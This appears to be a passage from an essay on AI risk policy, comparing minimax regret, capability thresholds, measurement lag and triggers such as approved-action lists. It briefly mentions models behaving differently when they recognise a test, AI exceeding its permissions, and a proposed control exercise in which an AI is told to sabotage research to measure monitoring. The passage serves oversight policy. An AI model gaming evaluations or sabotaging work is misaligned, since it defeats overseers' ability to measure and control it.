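Reporting has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest average loss whenever the chance of losing control is between 1.6% and 74%, so people who disagree widely about the risk could support it. But the rule of minimizing maximum regret is very sensitive to the worst outcome included. If losing control caused a loss of a million with no precautions and 400,000 with reporting, the rule would favour a ban however unlikely the disaster was. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning from enormous losses to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Their warning applies even more strongly to this rule because it ignores probability altogether.

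A capability threshold is more practical. A company or government decides in advance that if a model passes a certain test, nobody may use it without a certain safeguard. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still accept this rule if they agree that the tested ability would be dangerous without the safeguard.

Thresholds work only if measurements keep pace with AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so those tests could no longer detect further gains. Benchmarks also leave out much of the ambiguity and coordination in real research, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that rules that apply only to public releases of models also miss research automation inside companies.

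The threshold for acting must also allow for delay. If a capability doubles every *d* months, and it takes *t* months to test a model and put safeguards in place, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in the meantime. With a six-month delay and a doubling every four months, that factor is 2.8, so the threshold should be about a third of the dangerous level. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the factor is 64. Choosing a safe threshold therefore still requires a forecast of how fast progress could become.

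In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies warned in a white paper that a year's worth of advances might one day take only weeks. According to Olson, they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. But they add that once one begins, "the window for action may close". They want governments to be able to pause or slow the automation of AI research if necessary. A threshold would be much more useful if governments had that ability before a model reached it.

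Some triggers don't depend on testing a model's abilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a list of the actions their AI systems may take without human approval. A company could check this list immediately, so a rule could require an outside review before the company allowed AI to start a large training run by itself. The list would not reveal a system that exceeded its permissions, so Chan and colleagues also propose telling an AI to sabotage research in a controlled environment and measuring how often the company's monitoring catches it.
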